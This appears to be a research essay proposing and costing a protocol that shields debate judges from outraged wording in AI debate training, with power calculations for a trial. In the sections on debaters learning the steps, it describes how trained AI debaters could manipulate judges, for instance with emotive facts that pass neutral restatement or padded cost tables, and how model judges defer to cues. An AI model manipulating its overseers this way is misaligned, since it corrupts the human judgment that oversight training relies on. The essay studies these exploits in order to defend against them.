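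## Which checks could go into a judging protocol, and how would they be tested?

Protecting debate judges from outrage currently means combining steps that researchers have mostly tested separately and outside debate. The combination below might help, but it is slow, and some of its steps could make verdicts worse. Testing it would take several thousand judges, then a second round against debaters trained to beat it.

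### A candidate protocol

The judge reads the debate as usual, which takes about 15 minutes including a quick verdict, and then goes through six steps. The ten-minute pause matches the delay that worked best in the ultimatum game, but the other times are guesses.

| Step | What the judge does | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional verdict | Records which side she leans towards, how sure she is and how angry she feels | 1 |
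| Filled pause | Works on something unrelated, with the speeches off the screen | 10 |
| Neutral restatement | Sums up each side's case in words that its own advocate would accept, without praise or blame | 4 |
| Considering the opposite | Asks whether the argument that influenced her most would have counted as much if it had favoured the other side | 2 |
| Table | Lists the main consequences of each option, and the rights, promises and duties at stake | 5 |
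| Final verdict | Picks a side and gives reasons, knowing from the start that a reviewer may ask about them | 3 |

The provisional verdict mainly helps the organiser, who can see which verdicts the protocol changed and whether the angriest judges changed theirs most. It takes a minute but may be the riskiest step, because people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. The organiser could ask only one judge in five for a provisional verdict, which is enough to monitor the protocol and leaves the other judges uncommitted.

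The pause gives anger time to fade, but the judge may brood or forget the arguments.

The restatement lets her return to the arguments without rereading the insults. However, an angry judge may restate the case she dislikes poorly, so it might be better to have a language model write both restatements. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite arguments to make them more or less emotional. Crowdworkers compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals and rated their similarity at 4.5 out of 5 on average, where 4 means minor details differ and 5 means only the style or tone differs. A minor detail can decide a case, so each debater should be able to correct the restatement of its own side before the judge sees it.

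Considering the opposite takes two minutes and tests the argument the judge relies on most, though it may also push her towards the middle when her first view was right. The cost-benefit table can bring in consequences that both debaters left out, but a judge who is still angry can enter her outrage in it as an absolute principle. In Lerner and colleagues' experiment, the prospect of a review weakened the effect of unrelated anger, but a judge who is angry at the case itself could write a defence of her first view.

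A language-model judge can skip the pause, since waiting doesn't change what it computes. It also shouldn't see its own provisional verdict, so an organiser could collect that verdict in a separate session. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested how model judges react to cues such as an authority's opinion or an earlier verdict, and found that even a hedged remark from no particular authority reversed about 10% of correct verdicts. The most advanced judges put in more effort when they saw a cue but still deferred to it, so longer reasoning may not solve the problem.

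Some model judges already have instructions similar to the later steps. Prasad and Nguyen told theirs to state each argument in its strongest form, ignore how it was presented, and weigh arguments from principle against practical ones without automatically favouring the practical side.

### What a pause costs

Liu and colleagues paid judges $4.50 for a task they expected to take 15 minutes, a rate of $18 an hour. The table applies that rate to slower judging.

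| | Minutes per verdict | Cost per verdict | Verdicts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 15 | $4.50 | 4 |
| Ten idle minutes | 25 | $7.50 | 2.4 |
| Full protocol, with an idle pause | 40 | $12.00 | 1.5 |
| Pause spent on another debate | 18 | $5.40 | 3.3 |

The last row assumes that the judge reads a second debate during the pause and then needs three minutes to remind herself of the first. This recovers most of the lost output, but anger at the second debate could carry over to the first, so calm debates, such as one on a tax rule, are the safest filler. Recent verdicts can also influence the next one. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that successive rulings in asylum and immigration cases suggest court judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, as if granting one claim made the next less likely to be valid. If the organiser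 shuffles the debates, errors of this kind favour neither side on average.

Another way to save money is to pause only when the judge reports strong anger. She can rate her anger without saying which side she favours, so the rating needn't commit her to a verdict. If one debate in five triggered the pause, the average verdict would take 17 minutes and cost $5.10. But some judges won't notice or admit that they are angry, and a debater could learn to keep a judge's anger just below the threshold.

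UK AISI leaves open whether slower judging is worth the loss of training data. The answer depends partly on which errors the extra time removes. Averaging many verdicts reduces random errors, but it doesn't reduce a consistent bias towards inflammatory wording.

Suppose calm judges would split evenly on a question, and outrage shifts verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, the size of the effect Liu and colleagues found for padding, jargon and similar devices. Suppose also that ten idle minutes halve the shift to 4.3 points. An organiser who averages N verdicts can expect a typical error, in percentage points, of

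√(shift² + 2,500/N),

where 2,500/N is the random part. The table compares what the same money buys.

| Budget | Quick verdicts | Typical error | Verdicts after a pause | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | 10 | 18.0 points | 6 | 20.9 points |
| $135 | 30 | 12.5 points | 18 | 12.5 points |
| $4,500 | 1,000 | 8.7 points | 600 | 4.8 points |

The organiser should buy quick verdicts if the budget is below about $135, and slower ones if it is larger. Training draws on thousands of verdicts, which favours the pause. But this assumes that a pause halves the effect of outrage on debate judges, which no experiment has shown. If the pause had no effect, the organiser would get 40% fewer verdicts with no benefit.

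The calculation also treats all the verdicts as answers to one question. In training, each verdict may be on a different debate, so collecting fewer verdicts means covering fewer topics. A model trained to predict human verdicts might then do worse on topics missing from its training data, and the calculation leaves out that loss.

Collecting more verdicts from a language model may help even less, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with a majority of five. This example is weak because majority voting wouldn't be expected to help a judge that is wrong more than half the time, even if the votes were independent. But an accurate model would also gain little from extra votes if the same inflammatory phrase misled every copy.

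### Why a smaller average error may not be enough

A check that halves the average effect of outrage could still fail once debaters have trained against it. Geoffrey Irving warns in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that trained debaters may steer towards whatever the judge still gets wrong.

Suppose a designer tests two checks against ten kinds of inflammatory wording. The first removes the effect of nine kinds but leaves a 20-point shift for the tenth, stories about a named child. The second leaves a 4-point shift for each of the ten. If debaters use each kind equally often, the first check looks better, with an average shift of 2 points instead of 4. But a debater that learns from verdicts will soon tell stories about a named child in nearly every debate. The shift will then be close to 20 points under the first check and still 4 under the second.

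A designer should therefore measure the largest shift that debaters can find. The post notes that developers can always see which questions reach the judges, because these depend on how the trained debaters behave. Developers could rerun the test on wording taken from late in training. The human experiments so far don't measure the largest shift. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* acknowledges that its debaters argued fixed, assigned statements, so its results concern average cases rather than the worst ones a debater could reach.

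Irving also proposes a rule that assumes the judge will get some answers wrong and that no one knows which ones. One debater argues that a claim is true and the other tries to refute it. The second debater may replace the judge's answers with its own, but only on a small fraction ε of questions. The first debater can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors.

A designer could apply a rough version of this to the judge's table. Suppose the judge supports payment for kidneys because she expects more donors to come forward and thinks a regulator could protect the poor ones. The opponent, who may change one entry, rewrites the second to say that protection would fail. If that reverses her verdict, the case for payment depended on a single judgment that anger or a clever speech could have distorted.

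But many sound arguments also depend on a single judgment. Wei Dai raises a similar problem in a comment on the post. The opponent could rewrite only the answers that matter to the question at hand, which cover a tiny fraction of all possible questions, and the other debater would then find it very hard to win. Dai also asks how anyone could choose ε. Irving suggests, among other options, raising it until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it a little. He admits that this "isn't amazing", since it bases the level of protection on what still allows useful work instead of on what is safe.

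### Debaters that learn the steps

A debater could also learn to exploit the protocol. The pause and the neutral restatement mostly protect against quick anger and strong words. So a debater might leave out the word "monstrous" and mention that one donor, a cleaner with two sons, signed her consent form on the day her rent was due. This detail seems mild, and it stays in the neutral restatement because it is a fact. The judge works out what it suggests while filling in the table, and gets angry at the end of the protocol instead of the beginning. She may also trust the conclusion more because she reached it herself, even if the cleaner's case was one in a thousand.

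Debaters could also exploit the table. A debater could offer "payment treats the poor as spare parts" as a principle, which the judge could copy into a row without estimating a probability. It could also suggest a dozen minor harms to make its side of the table look fuller. An organiser could limit each side to three rows, but Kenton and colleagues found that a similar rule, a word limit, kept the critic from explaining its points fully. They expect debate training to produce debaters that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

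Debaters could learn what sways a judge from the judge's written reasons. El and Zou trained some models only on which campaign messages simulated voters preferred, and others on the voters' written thoughts as well. Averaged over two models, those trained on preferences alone won 53.3% of comparisons with the untrained model, and those also trained on the thoughts won 54.0%. The difference is small, but a judge who writes "the story about the cleaner decided it for me" gives the debater a clear idea of what to repeat. The organiser could train debaters only on the verdict and show the reasons only to reviewers, but debaters would then also lose useful feedback, such as which evidence the judge found sound.

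To find such weaknesses before real training, a developer could keep one debater fixed and train only its opponent, rewarding it for winning. *Can we trust the judge* describes this as a suggestion by Buhl and colleagues for exposing flaws that a human judge might miss. The developer would assign this opponent the wrong side of cases with known answers and see which arguments win anyway.

Paying people to judge all of this training would be too expensive, since 10,000 verdicts under the full protocol would cost $120,000 at $12 each. The developer could instead train the debater against a model that imitates judges following the protocol, then show people only the final debates. El and Zou give some reason to think that tricks learned this way also work on people. One of their models learned to write product descriptions for simulated customers, who preferred its descriptions to the untrained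 model's 55.9% of the time. Human participants preferred the trained model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

The developer should also track the judge's accuracy throughout training, using cases whose answers don't affect the rewards. Kenton and colleagues did this with mathematics problems. They measured how closely the judge's verdicts matched the true answers, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation, and treated a fall in that score as a sign that the solver was exploiting the judge. Without such cases, the developer could mistake rising rewards for progress and couldn't tell when to stop training.

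It would also help if different people wrote the checks and the attacks. *Grounded but Not Immune* warns that its fixes probably look more effective than they would be in practice, because the researchers wrote them knowing which cue the judges would see. A designer who has spent weeks on the word "monstrous" may write a protocol that handles that word well but handles other cues, such as the cleaner's rent, badly.

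### A trial with and without the check

The first trial can use fixed debates. Suppose each is about whether a clinic misled its kidney donors about the risks, with side A accusing the clinic and side B defending it. The experimenter writes a neutral version, then adds inflammatory wording to one side only. Side A might call the clinic's conduct monstrous, or side B might accuse the critics of smearing surgeons who save lives. The experimenter randomly assigns each judge to one of four groups, which differ in which side uses the inflammatory wording and whether the judge follows the protocol.

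Chen and Eger's procedure would suit the rewriting. If a classifier found that a rewrite lacked the intended emotional tone, their model tried again, up to five times. People then confirmed which texts evoked stronger emotions. For this trial, readers should also confirm that the heated version makes people angry and adds no facts.

A pilot should first test whether outraged wording changes verdicts. Chen and Eger found that changing an argument's emotional intensity left judgments of its convincingness unchanged in more than half of cases. In the rest, emotion helped more often than it hurt. But they didn't look at anger separately, and they cite an earlier study in which anger made arguments less convincing. If outraged wording turns judges against the debater who uses it, a check might protect that debater from a backlash rather than prevent an unfair advantage.

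Each person should judge only one debate, so that anger from an earlier one can't carry over. Half of the judges in each group should read the sides in reverse order. Judges without the protocol should rate their anger only after the verdict, since being asked about it beforehand might itself work as a check.

The size of the trial depends on how small an effect it needs to detect. Liu and colleagues define their 8.6-point shift as half the gap between verdicts when side A uses a device and when side B does. If outrage shifts verdicts by the same amount and the protocol halves that shift, the results should look like this.

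| | Choose A when A is heated | Choose A when B is heated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 58.6% | 41.4% | 17.2 points |
| Check | 54.3% | 45.7% | 8.6 points |

The trial has to detect the 8.6-point difference between the two gaps. With n judges in each group and choices near 50%, each percentage in the table has a variance of about 0.25/n. The difference between the gaps combines four of them, so its standard error is

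√(4 × 0.25/n) = 1/√n.

A two-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of giving a significant result when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Setting 0.086 equal to 2.8/√n gives n ≈ 1,060 judges in each group, or 4,240 in all, more than eleven times as many as Liu and colleagues had.

Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of their 400 participants for reading too fast or failing a check on the story. At that rate, the experimenter would have to recruit about 4,600 people. Paying them would cost roughly $38,000 if the full protocol takes 40 minutes.

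A smaller trial could detect only a stronger check. If the protocol removed the shift entirely, 265 judges in each group would be enough. But if outrage shifts verdicts by only 4.3 points, detecting a check that halves the shift would take about 4,240 judges in each group. The shift could well be that small, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one model.

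The chance of detecting the protocol's average effect also depends on the number of debates. Suppose the protocol's effect on the gap varies across debates with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 debates, the chance falls from 80% to about 62%, however evenly the experimenter divides the judges. With 100 debates, it falls to about 76%.

A positive result would show that the whole protocol works, but not which steps are necessary. The pause is the most expensive step, so the next trial could compare the full protocol with a version that leaves it out. If judges resist outrage equally well without the pause, dropping it would cut the cost of each verdict from $12 to $9.

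### Cases where the outrage is warranted

The trial should also include clinics that deserve anger. The experimenter can write the case files so that half of the clinics misled their donors and half did not. Whichever side uses the heated wording, the accusation will then be true in some cases and false in others, so the experimenter can measure how well participants tell true accusations from false ones, as well as the shift in their judgments.

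This needs no extra judges, because the same 4,240 people provide 1,060 verdicts for each combination of guilt or innocence with check or no check. The standard error for the change in discernment is again about 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either way. If discernment were 30 points both with and without the check, the experimenter could rule out a loss of more than about 6 points.

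The files should differ in how obvious the wrong is. If every guilty clinic had forged its consent forms, even a judge whose anger the protocol had dulled would find against it. Some files should describe clinics that hid a small risk or mentioned a large one only in small print, because anger might help a judge notice these wrongs. The protocol fails the trial if it halves the effect of heated wording but makes judges miss many of these clinics.
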